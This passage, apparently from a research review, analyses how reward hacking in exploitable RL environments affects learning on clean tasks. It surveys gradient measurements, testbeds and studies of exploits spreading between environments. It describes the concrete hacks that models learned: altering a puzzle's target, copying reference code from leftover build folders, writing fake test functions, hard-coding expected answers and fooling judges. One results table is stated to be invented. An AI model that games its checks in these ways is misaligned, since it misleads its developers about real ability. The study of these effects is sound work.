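with a floor of 10% for every task. Here $g_i$ is the task's gradient, and $\eta$ is a temperature: lower values favour the long gradients more strongly. If length indicated how much there was to gain, this should have raised average test accuracy. It fell in five of six cases.

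| Model | Four domains, equal sampling | Four domains, by gradient length | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, by gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |

The largest loss came in the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics run. Its arithmetic score rose from 99.2% to 99.6%, while its DeepScaleR score fell from 41.4% to 34.2% and its MATH score from 68.4% to 64.2%. At all three temperatures, every model also did worse on the four domains than it did with equal sampling. The tables don't include the spread between repeated runs, so differences of half a point may be due to chance.

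Wu and colleagues did not choose any of these tasks for being exploitable, so their results show that a long gradient is not in itself a sign of cheating. A developer should instead compare each environment's gradient length with its own past values. Their theoretical explanation is that, for an objective that meets two standard smoothness conditions, the squared gradient length divided by the remaining room for improvement lies between $2\mu$ and $2\beta$, where $\mu$ and $\beta$ describe how the objective curves. A longer gradient therefore tends to mean more left to learn within a task, but this comparison is unreliable between tasks because the constants differ. The argument comes from convex optimization, so for language models it is only a guide.

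The obvious way to measure gradient length gives figures that are too high. If $g$ is the true gradient and $\hat g$ is the estimate from a batch of $B$ samples, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g\rVert^2=\lVert g\rVert^2+\tfrac1B\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma),$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ adds up the sampling variance over all the weights. A language model has billions of weights, so the second term can be large, and an environment with few prompts in the batch will seem to have a long gradient. Wu and colleagues split each batch into two halves, computed a gradient from each and took the dot product of the two. The noise in the halves is independent, so it averages out. With GRPO, all rollouts of a prompt should go into the same half, because their advantages depend on one another. To save computation, the researchers used only the last of the model's attention blocks. A check on one model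 found the same tasks dominating in the first and middle blocks.

### What this does to advantage shares

Absolute advantage is much easier to log than gradients, but it tracks gradient length only within a task. In Wu and colleagues' runs, the same amount of advantage gave a much shorter gradient on MATH than on FinQA. Reward, prompt length and response length did not explain the differences in gradient length between tasks either.

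The effect on the ten-environment example could be large. The exploitable environment in that example had 43% of the absolute advantage when its exploit worked half the time. If each unit of advantage there produced a gradient 5.7 times as long as in the clean environments, its share of the summed gradient lengths would be 81%. (5.7 is the square root of 33, borrowed only for scale.) If the gradient were instead 1/5.7 as long, the share would be 12%, barely more than its tenth of the prompts. Advantage shares alone therefore can't show which environment dominates the updates.

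They can still show when one environment's contribution rises or falls. But they could fail to show even this when an exploit takes over, because the model starts to write a different kind of text, such as a three-line program instead of a long solution, and the ratio of gradient length to absolute advantage may change as a result. A developer can measure this ratio in each environment, and measure it again whenever the model starts producing a different kind of rollout.

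### The angle between gradients

The usual measure of how well two environments' gradients align is the cosine,

$$\cos(g_j,g_k)=\frac{\langle g_j,g_k\rangle}{\lVert g_j\rVert\,\lVert g_k\rVert},$$

which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Most measured cosines are close to zero. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code, then measured the cosines between the total weight changes from each run. The cosines averaged around 0.00001 after reinforcement learning, whereas their absolute values ranged from about 0.1 to 1 after training on worked examples.

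A cosine near zero does not rule out harm, though. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model jointly on mathematics, code, question answering and creative writing. The cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed near zero throughout. Yet when they trained on the domains one after another, the question-answering stage lowered the mathematics score from 66.5 to 59.9. The two gradients consistently conflicted in some parts of the network and agreed in others, and a single cosine for the whole model hides this. The researchers treat these local measurements only as a hint of where the interference occurs.

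Averaging over time can hide conflict too. *ORPG* (2026), which trains one model on several reward objectives at once, notes that the average cosine for a step can be positive even when individual updates within that step conflict. How often the cosine is negative is therefore worth logging along with its average. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), which uses these angles to choose training domains, scales every gradient to length one before adding it to a running average, so that one unusually long gradient can't dominate the average for many steps. It also ranks domains against one another, because all the cosines are small.

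Small cosines between gradients are hard to interpret because sampling noise lengthens both gradients, which pulls the cosine toward zero. One safeguard is to split a single environment's batch in half and compute the cosine between the two halves' gradients. If that is also near zero, the batch is too small to reveal a conflict with another environment.

### Rollouts and silent groups

An environment's share of computing capacity can differ greatly from its share of the tasks in each update. In the second stage of Maco-RL, Zhang and colleagues gave an office-assistant environment 5% of the capacity for generating rollouts, because they assign more capacity to environments whose tasks take longer. In a test from that stage, the same environment supplied 8 of the 32 tasks in each update, or 25%. A developer needs both figures, plus the share that remains after any filtering.

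The rate of silent groups should also be split into groups where every attempt failed and groups where every attempt succeeded. Before training, Zhang and colleagues had a model attempt each task eight times. In the first stage, about 73% of both the software-repair tasks and the terminal tasks gave the same result on all eight attempts. For software repair, 66% of tasks always failed and 7% always succeeded. For terminal tasks, 20% always failed and 53% always succeeded. A single silent-group rate would not show that the software-repair tasks were mostly too hard and the terminal tasks mostly too easy.

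When code averages over tokens, long rollouts with no learning signal dilute the update more than short ones, so counting groups is not enough. Yu and colleagues therefore measured the share of response tokens that carried a learning signal and found that it varied between domains.

### A score that the exploit cannot fool

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scorers, recommends recording a trusted reward beside the training reward. It concludes that the damage depends less on how often a scorer errs than on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. Random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable errors can stall honest progress or make it collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. An audit before training can therefore miss the problem, so Gupta and Joshi advise measuring the scorer's errors on the model's own outputs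 at both the start and the end of training.

The trusted check can run on a random sample of rollouts instead of all of them. With a sample of 400, the 95% margin of error on an honest success rate is at most about 5 percentage points.

The share of exploits among rewarded rollouts is worth measuring separately. In an early mixed run, Zhang and colleagues found the model copying reference code from places such as leftover build folders and software caches. It did this in 12.33% of all rollouts in that environment, but in 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward. The second figure matters more for training because the update reinforces rewarded rollouts. Together, the figures imply that at most 29% of all rollouts earned a positive reward and at most about 16% were honest successes. The researchers then removed the leaks they had found.

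A trusted judge can become unreliable. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, models trained against judges that reason before scoring also learned to fool the separate judge meant to measure real quality. When a program can compute the right answer exactly, it is a safer measure.

### Testbeds with two rewards

*Countdown-Code*, a number puzzle built by Khalifa and colleagues, has such a program. The model receives two files. One contains the given numbers, the target and a blank space for an expression, and the other contains the test. The model can edit either file before returning both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target and uses each original number exactly once. Training uses the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting, while the true reward is used only for measurement.

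One problem is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. After a few failed attempts, a 3-billion-parameter model changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. It received a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, a combination the researchers define as cheating. The average proxy reward minus the average true reward equals the cheating rate minus the rate of correct answers that fail the test. This definition misses cases where a model disables the test but also answers correctly, so logging changes to the files is worthwhile too.

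The researchers trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The clearest evidence of lost learning comes from the 7-billion-parameter model that ended up cheating almost always, because its true reward fell as the cheating spread. When the researchers deleted the few cheating examples from its earlier fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning with the loophole still open, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78.

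They also varied the share of cheating examples among the 2,000 used for fine-tuning, setting it at 5%, 10% or 20%. In all three small models they tested, cheating started later with the 5% share than with the higher shares. One model ended up cheating about 80% of the time whatever the share. Another ended up cheating about 19% of the time with the 5% share and roughly 45% to 52% of the time with the higher shares. Experimenters can change this share to adjust how strongly an exploit takes hold.

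*Countdown-Code* has no clean tasks in its training, so it can measure honest learning lost inside the exploitable environment but not outside it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) is closer to a mixed setup. Its six toy environments contain prompts with and without an exploit, and define separate rewards for the intended task and the exploit. The model has only 135 million parameters, so repeated runs should take little compute.

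### The deciding comparison

Suppose 30% of the prompts in a mixture are exploitable. Four kinds of run could show whether the clean tasks lose out, and why:

- The open run uses the full mixture with the exploits available.
- The closed run uses the same prompts, but the scorer no longer rewards the exploits. It must treat honest attempts exactly as before.
- The removed run drops the exploitable environments and keeps the number of clean rollouts per update the same.
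- The silent run replaces the exploitable prompts with prompts that yield no gradient. A simple way to do this is to generate the exploitable rollouts as usual and set their advantages to zero.

All the results in this table are invented.

| Run | Honest score on clean tasks | Attempts at clean tasks that try to cheat | Rollouts per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 44% | 5% | 1,000 |
| Closed | 50% | 0% | 1,000 |
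| Removed | 49% | 0% | 700 |
| Silent | 48% | 0% | 1,000 |

Starvation is the 6-point gap between the closed run and the open run. The silent run separates its two causes. It scores 2 points below the closed run because rollouts on the other 30% of prompts were wasted, when honest practice on them would have helped the clean tasks a little. It scores 4 points above the open run, and this difference is the harm from the exploit's gradients.

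Part of that harm may come from the cheating habit spreading to clean tasks. In the open run, 5% of attempts at clean tasks are futile attempts to cheat, and the other 95% succeed 46.3% of the time (44 divided by 0.95). If honest attempts in place of the futile ones would have succeeded equally often, spread accounts for 2.3 of the 4 points and competing gradients for the remaining 1.7. Spread would account for less if the model mostly tries to cheat on problems it can't solve anyway. This calculation also ignores any learning the model lost by wasting attempts during training.

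The removed run scores 1 point above the silent run because the silent run's average includes 300 rollouts without a signal, which makes each update smaller. Adam rescales the updates, so this gap might disappear in practice. The removed run also needs 30% fewer rollouts.

Other results would call for other remedies. If the open run matched the silent run and both trailed the closed one, the exploit's gradients would be harmless, so scaling them down would not help. If the removed run beat the closed run, the additional environments would be hurting performance on the clean tasks even without exploits, and the problem would be mixing rather than cheating. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison for ordinary tasks and found that mixing helped. After the same number of office tasks, a model trained on a mixture peaked at 80.3% on an office benchmark, compared with 76.5% for one trained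 on office tasks alone.

Researchers should turn off two settings in all four runs because either would spoil the comparison. Code that replaces silent groups with new prompts would give the silent run extra clean tasks, and a penalty for drifting from a reference model produces a gradient even when every advantage is zero. Researchers should also compare whole learning curves, since a temporary burst of exploit gradients could delay learning on the clean tasks without changing final performance on them. Repeating the four runs with 5%, 10% and 30% exploitable prompts would show how the harm grows with their share.

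Researchers would need repeated runs of each kind, because exploits can take over at different times in different runs, or not at all. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 5 of 10 runs on the same mathematics task collapsed after the model learned to fool its judge. At that rate, there is about a one in eight chance that none of three runs would collapse. They also warn that several central results in the field rest on a single run. Even without collapses, if scores on the clean tasks had a standard deviation of 2 points between repeated runs, researchers would need about 17 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points.

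### The nearest experiment so far

No published study appears to have done all four runs. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) did two of them, open and closed, for a single kind of task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems, with five runs of 400 steps in each condition. The open condition used the problems' original tests, about three per problem, which accept some wrong programs. The closed condition used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Both conditions used the same problems, random seeds and amount of computation.

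Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the weak tests. On 292 problems outside the training set, scored with the strong tests, the models trained on the strong tests were only 0.20 points ahead (90% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.74). This meets the standard Zhang set in advance for ruling out a loss of 1.5 points, though the experiment could have missed a smaller loss.

A later breakdown gives more direct evidence about clean tasks. Among the held-out problems from the same collection, the strong tests gave an advantage of 1.60 points on the 47 whose original tests let wrong programs through, but only 0.03 points on the other 81. Zhang calls this analysis exploratory, and five problems account for 60% of the 1.60-point advantage.

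The closest available measurement showed almost no loss on clean tasks, but it was a mild test of the idea. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed flat throughout training, and the study found no sign that the models were learning to exploit the weak tests. There was therefore no burst of exploit gradients to crowd out honest learning. The stronger tests also rejected some correct programs, so using them did more than close the loophole.

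## Whether exploiting spreads to tasks that have no exploit

A model that has learned to cheat in some environments may also try to cheat in environments that have no exploit. These attempts earn no reward, and each one takes the place of an honest attempt.

Exploiting can spread because the same weights produce the model's behaviour in every environment. According to the formula from Nguyen and colleagues, reinforcing one rollout makes another more likely if the gradients of their log-probabilities point in similar directions. Suppose a model earns reward on a coding task by searching the folder for the tests and copying the expected answers. Searching a folder makes sense in almost any coding task, so an update that encourages it in one environment probably encourages it in others. In a clean environment, the search finds no answers, and the rollout fails unless the model then solves the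 problem.

Attempts to cheat on a clean task directly lower the success rate, because they always fail. If they make up a fraction $q$ of the rollouts, and honest attempts succeed with probability $p$, the success rate drops from $p$ to $(1-q)p$. With $p=2\%$ and $q=30\%$, it drops to 1.4%. The share of groups of 16 rollouts with at least one success then falls from 28% to 20%, so the model learns from about a quarter fewer groups.

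A clean environment also works against the habit, because a failed attempt to cheat scores below the group's average whenever another rollout succeeds. Under the update rule in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, the push on cheating is

$$-\,q\,(1-q)\,p.$$

With $q=30\%$, the correction is −0.105 on a task that honest attempts solve half the time, but only −0.0042 on one they solve 2% of the time. That is 25 times weaker, or about 14 times weaker with GRPO's division and groups of 16. The habit should therefore last longest on the hardest tasks, where successes are already rare.

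This is only arithmetic, and most experiments do not test it directly. They usually measure whether exploiting spreads to other exploitable tasks, where it still earns reward.

### From one prompt to another

Deng and colleagues provide the most detailed record of exploiting spreading between prompts, from 325 training runs. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems that had one of two loopholes. In one, the prompt says that run_tests() will check the program but doesn't show that function, so the model can write its own. In the other, a program earns full reward if it passes the examples in the prompt, so the model can hard-code the answers. The runs cover 33 training recipes, with differences such as model size, prompt order, learning rate and rollouts per prompt. The runs produced more than 19 million rollouts, each labelled correct, hacking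 or other.

The researchers used these records to build SimHack, a simulator that predicts a recipe's hacking onset, the step at which at least half of rollouts exploit. It predicts a range of likely steps instead of a single one because repeated runs differ.

SimHack doesn't model the weights. For each prompt, it keeps only the probabilities of the three kinds of rollout. A simulated training step draws rollouts for the prompts in the batch, gives each an advantage as GRPO would, and then adjusts the probabilities for every prompt, including those outside the batch. If $\Delta_t$ holds the changes since the start of training in the logits for correct and hacking rollouts, the update, leaving out a smoothing term, is

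$$\Delta_{t+1}=(1+\eta A_t)\odot\Delta_t+\eta\, b_t,$$

where $\eta$ follows the learning rate and $\odot$ means that the multiplication is done entry by entry. The matrix $b_t$ adds new changes, and $A_t$ (a matrix here, not an advantage) strengthens or weakens existing ones. Both depend on the batch. For prompt $i$ and behaviour $k$,

$$b_t[i,k]=\langle V[i,k],\,e_t\rangle,\qquad e_t=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I_t|}\sum_{r}\frac{a_r}{n_r}\,U[i_r,c_r].$$

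Here $\mathcal I_t$ is the set of prompts in the batch, rollout $r$ has advantage $a_r$, prompt $i_r$ and behaviour $c_r$, and $n_r$ is the number of rollouts for that prompt. Each combination of prompt and behaviour has a "sender" vector $U$, which determines how it influences other prompts, and a "receiver" vector $V$, which determines how they influence it. A rewarded hack on one prompt therefore makes hacking more likely on another if the first prompt's sender vector and the second's receiver vector point in similar directions. $A_t$ works the same way with its own vectors. The researchers fitted all of these vectors to the behaviour they observed in real runs.

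In the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe, then predicted the onset for the larger model under eight recipes. On average, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3%. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%. For one recipe, both errors are zero, probably because none of its runs reached the onset and the study counts such runs as reaching it at the last step. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. Although it was fitted only to runs with 16 rollouts per prompt, SimHack also predicted the onset for 32 and 64 rollouts, with errors of 19% and 8%. The ten small runs used about as much computing time as three runs of the larger model.

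The fitted vectors can also be used to rank prompts by how much they spread hacking. The top-ranked prompt was about counting the ways to colour a grid, and a typical hack returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others. How common a behaviour is at first doesn't predict whether it will spread. In the version with visible examples, wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common at first and obvious hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. One likely reason is that hard-coding works on every problem, whereas a wrong program works only on the problem it was written for.

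The order of the prompts strongly affects when hacking begins. Deng and colleagues compared eight orderings of the same problems. Four were baselines: random order, the most hack-prone problems first, the most hack-prone last, and the easiest first. The other four were hand-designed orders that the researchers chose because SimHack predicted a late onset of hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these four than with the baselines. Accuracy on honest solutions before the onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay did not reduce honest learning.

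When training started with the easiest problems, a common practice, exploiting began earlier than with many of the other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when there are few honest successes to compete with the exploit. Wu and Tang's experiment supports this explanation, since limiting the honest successes in each update made the exploit take over sooner.

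Every problem in these runs had a loophole, so hacking earned reward wherever it spread. The equations would also apply to clean prompts, where a hack never earns reward. Deng and colleagues did not fit SimHack to a mixed run, but if researchers did, the receiver vectors of the clean prompts would show how strongly hacking spreads to those prompts from others.

### From one environment to another

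Researchers trained two much larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of exploitable coding environments without telling them about the exploits beforehand. Many of the exploits could not be memorized as a single trick that always worked. Both models learned to exploit the environments. Afterward, they tried to cheat more often than the original models in unfamiliar environments, including some built quite differently from those in training.

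Exploiting spread unevenly, though, and was strongest on coding tasks similar to the training tasks and on tasks where the model could easily guess how the scoring worked. On other tasks, the models often tried one exploit and stopped looking for others when it failed. Tests of broader misbehaviour showed almost no change. The researchers' best guess is that the models learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive to cheat.

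Whether such a preference would harm performance much on a clean task depends on when the model tries to cheat. GPT-OSS 120b sometimes attempted a problem honestly and cheated only after failing. On a clean task, this would waste some computation but lose few honest solutions. A model that tries an exploit first and then gives up would lose more of them.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on some of the same environments. They measured hacking on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on the ImpossibleBench tasks based on short programming problems. It rose only slightly on those based on repairing real software, and on single-reply tasks such as writing a thank-you note scored by counting certain phrases.

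They also tested versions of the model that they had first trained to follow a written list of rules, including one never to game an evaluation. These versions still learned to hack on coding tasks, but on the single-reply tasks they hacked about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same exploit training. The rule seems to have worked better on tasks less like the exploitable ones.

Another result shows why such experiments need a control run. After exploit training, one of the rule-following models lied more often on a separate honesty test. Lying also increased after reinforcement learning on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that the researchers had not made exploitable, so some of the apparent spread of cheating to other tasks may be a general effect of more training.

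In Anthropic's experiment with 80 exploitable environments, a large model learned to exploit them, then misbehaved seriously in simulated tests where this could earn a high score. It appeared to behave well in tests that had no clear scorer or no reward for misbehaving. Clean environments in a mixed run all have scorers, so the misbehaviour might still spread to them. But the tests measured misbehaviour, not how quickly the model learned clean tasks.

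### When exploits barely take hold

Some experiments have produced little exploiting that could spread. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each problem has an exploitable scorer and a secure one, so the difference between their rewards is a rough measure of cheating. EleutherAI tried many kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Unless prompted to look for exploits, the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all. In one run, the difference between the two rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself, and part of that difference came from honest programs with bugs that the exploitable scorer had missed.

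The group then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in less than 5%. GPT-OSS was therefore more inclined to cheat in new ways, though the two models were about equally able to. Only the inclination would affect honest learning on a clean task, where nobody would be asking the model to cheat.

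Deng and colleagues also used Qwen3 models, but in their runs hacking often became dominant. The variety of exploits may explain the difference. In each of their environments, one trick worked on every problem, so all the rewarded hacks reinforced much the same behaviour. With 26 types, each trick gets less reinforcement and the model has to learn when to use it. If that is right, a mixed suite whose exploits have little in common would produce a habit more slowly than one where the same flaw recurs. The two studies also used different prompts and model sizes, which could also explain the difference.

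Exploiting can also become more common without a visible loss in performance. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (ICML 2026) describes experiments in which models learned to exploit four test environments. They could earn reward by complying only in certain contexts, copying text to raise an automatic metric, altering an exposed score, or overrating their own answers. Standard measures of task performance sometimes stayed level or even improved as exploiting increased, and the exploits spread to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". This is some evidence against a large loss of honest learning. But an exploit can raise the standard metrics too, as copying text can, and a steady score doesn't show how much more the model would have learned with the exploit closed.

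Khursheed and colleagues likewise found that exploit training did little harm to their models' general ability. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell slightly. But the models were not being trained on science questions, so this result measures how well they kept an existing skill. It doesn't test for starvation, which concerns skills a model is still learning.

### Why some habits spread

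Biologists use the Price equation to describe how a trait becomes more or less common from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning. Let $s$ be a score for some trait of a rollout, such as 1 if the model searches for the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the rollout's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait score $T$ then changes by

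$$\Delta T=\mathbb E[\omega s]-\mathbb E[s]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s),$$

with averages taken over rollouts from before the update. The second step works because $\omega$ averages 1. (If the trait is something inside the model, such as an internal activation, the equation has a second term, because the same text can score differently after the update.)

For example, suppose 20% of rollouts search for the tests, and an update makes those rollouts 1.1 times as likely. The covariance is $0.2\times1.1-0.2=0.02$, so the share rises to 22%. Searching can become more common without earning the reward itself, as long as it appears more often in rollouts that the update makes more likely. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

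The researchers tested the equation by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that someone had suggested a particular answer. Only correct answers earned reward, whether or not they matched the hint. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then gave the trained models a fixed set of questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer.

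Hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time during training ended up with almost no influence on the answers. At 50%, one of the three runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong hint, and at 75% and 90%, two of the three runs each did. In every condition, the cumulative change calculated from the Price equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.016 on average across runs. A model trained without hints answered 99% of the hint-free arithmetic test questions correctly.

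Following a hint counts as an exploit here because it can earn reward without any arithmetic. The experiment therefore comes close to varying the exploitable share of a mixture, and it shows the habit of following hints carrying over to questions where doing so gives wrong answers. But a model can't tell a right hint from a wrong one without doing the sum, whereas a real exploitable environment may look quite different from a clean one. The result also doesn't show whether the hint-following models failed to learn arithmetic, or learned it and deferred to the hint anyway. Testing them without hints would show which.

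In a mixed run, a developer could apply the equation to the clean prompts alone. If attempts to cheat became more common on those prompts, where cheating never earns reward, training on another environment would probably be the cause. The equation couldn't show which environment was responsible, because it only describes changes between two saved versions of a model. It doesn't explain what caused those changes or predict later ones.

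*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

### Whether more clean environments help

Adding clean environments to a mixture could weaken an exploiting habit, since cheating fails there. How much it helps depends on how hard the new tasks are. Suppose half the attempts in one exploitable environment use an exploit that always works, and the other half fail. The toy update rule then gives a push of 0.25 toward cheating in that environment. Suppose also that the model tries to cheat in 30% of its attempts in the clean environments, and that a tenth of any push carries over to every other environment. Each clean environment then receives a push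 of 0.025 toward cheating from the exploitable one.

One clean environment is enough to reverse the habit on the clean tasks if honest attempts there succeed half the time, because its own correction is 0.105. At a 2% success rate, it takes 51 clean environments, or 23 with GRPO's division and groups of 16. These numbers come from invented assumptions, but they suggest a developer can't count on a set of hard clean tasks to suppress a habit learned elsewhere.

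In the one direct attempt at dilution, Khursheed and colleagues filled about a quarter of each training step with questions about the written rules, including the rule against gaming evaluations, and used a judge to reward answers that followed the rules. This had no measurable effect on how much the models hacked on ImpossibleBench. However, all the coding environments in the mixture were exploitable, and the added questions were single-turn conversations. Coding tasks with no exploit might have worked better because the same attempt to cheat would have failed on them.

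A separate experiment by the same researchers shows that a model can confine a habit to the setting where it is rewarded. They rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and penalized it for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 steps, the rate of harmful answers to new rewritten requests had risen from 8% to 82%. The rate barely rose for plain requests, but rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, which had not appeared in training. Exploiting might likewise leave clean tasks mostly unaffected if the model can recognise the exploitable environment. The researchers did not run a comparison without the plain requests, so the experiment can't show whether the penalties kept the habit from spreading.

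*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, an essay about training that alternates between objectives, distinguishes three outcomes: generalists, conditional policies and "strategy churn". The outcome depends on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to reuse the same internal mechanisms. A conditional policy would cheat only where cheating works, so performance on tasks without an exploit would suffer little. Churn could do more harm if the model repeatedly learned and unlearned the exploit.

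Clean environments might also encourage the model to think about what the scorer rewards. Training in them discourages a specific exploit because it fails there, but doesn't necessarily discourage this kind of thinking. It can even help with honest work, for example by leading the model to check the required format. A varied mixture could therefore weaken each exploit while strengthening a general tendency to seek reward.

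*Physics of RL* explores this possibility with a toy model. Each rollout either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't, and the policy has a separate skill level for each approach. The approach that earns more reward becomes more common, and the policy improves faster at each approach the more it uses it. Both approaches can eventually reach the same maximum reward. Progress in one environment partly carries over to others, so adding environments speeds up learning for both.

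In a single environment, reward-seeking takes over if it starts out more effective and the direct approach doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also take over from an equal start if its skill improves much faster. With many environments, a skill that transfers well has an extra advantage, so with enough of them, reward-seeking can take over even if it was very rare at the start. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the number of environments needed rises in a nearly straight line as the starting probability falls. Simulations with differing environments gave a similar result, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills.

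That last assumption matters most for a mixture of honest tasks. A commenter on the post pointed out that a useful skill such as arithmetic also carries over to many tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. If honest skills transfer better than reasoning about the scorer, training could favour honest work under the same mathematics. The model also treats the two kinds of skill as completely separate, which the post itself calls unrealistic. The post proposes testing the idea by training on larger and larger subsets of the same environments.

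Trait Selection Decomposition leads to a similar prediction. For a fixed amount of compute, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward. Adding clean environments wouldn't necessarily increase attempts at a particular exploit, because an exploit that fails in most environments is not a general strategy.

Evidence on whether ordinary training increases reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI used artificial documents to teach versions of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from different stages of reinforcement learning, that their grader preferred one thing and their users or developers another. Versions with more reinforcement learning more often chose what the grader preferred. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from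 before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in both training and environments, so we can't tell from these results whether the variety of environments, exploitable tasks or the amount of training produced the effect in o3.

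## Scaling advantages so that no environment dominates

A simple way to limit an exploit's effect on the rest of a mixture is to shrink the advantages from its environment. The developer doesn't need to know that the exploit exists, because the same rule applies to every environment. The training code subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar r$ as usual and then divides by some positive number $c$:

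$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{c}.$$

The methods in this section differ mainly in how they choose $c$.

### The problem of scale in Atari games

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) ran into the same difficulty when they trained a single agent on 57 Atari games in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*. The average return (the points still to come, with later ones counting for less) exceeded 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling. The size of a policy-gradient update grows in proportion to the return, so high-scoring games dominated the training.

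The usual remedy was to clip every reward to a small range. Clipping changes the goal, because an agent with clipped rewards learns to score often rather than highly. It also leaves an imbalance between games that give rewards often and games that rarely do.

PopArt instead keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the returns $G$ in each game:

$$\mu\leftarrow(1-\beta)\mu+\beta G,\qquad \nu\leftarrow(1-\beta)\nu+\beta G^2,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\nu-\mu^2}.$$

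The policy update then uses $(G-\mu)/\sigma-n(s)$ in place of the raw advantage, where $n(s)$ is a prediction of the normalized return. The network that chooses the agent's moves also produces this prediction, as a separate output. Whenever $\mu$ and $\sigma$ change, PopArt adjusts the final layer for that output so that its predictions stay the same when converted back into points.

On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, PopArt raised the agent's median score across the games from 59.7% to 110.7% when rewards were clipped. Without clipping, it raised the median from 0.3% to 107.0%, and the agent without PopArt learned almost nothing on at least half the games. Giving the agent separate predictions for each game without normalization made it slightly worse than the original, so the gain came from the normalization.

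Hessel and colleagues didn't have to tune $\beta$, which controls the running averages, but *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) reports that an agent's results on a set of simulated robot tasks varied considerably with the equivalent setting.

### No division, or division by each group

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes setting $c=1$, so that the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean. According to the paper, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. The paper's method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), also removes GRPO's division by response length. In a test on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two changes together made wrong answers much shorter and preserved accuracy.

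In a mixed suite, the extra weight can be useful because hard clean environments are most at risk of being crowded out. Bay and Yearick explain that, with very large groups, GRPO's division changes the objective from the average success rate $p$ to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a one-point gain at a success rate of 2% counts 3.6 times as much as a one-point gain at 50%. With groups of 16, the factor is only 1.9, because a group with both successes and failures can be scaled up at most about twice as much as an evenly split one, and the many silent groups get no boost.

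For a large collection of mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that GRPO's division of advantages by the standard deviation of rewards raises the gradient share of extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation with artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

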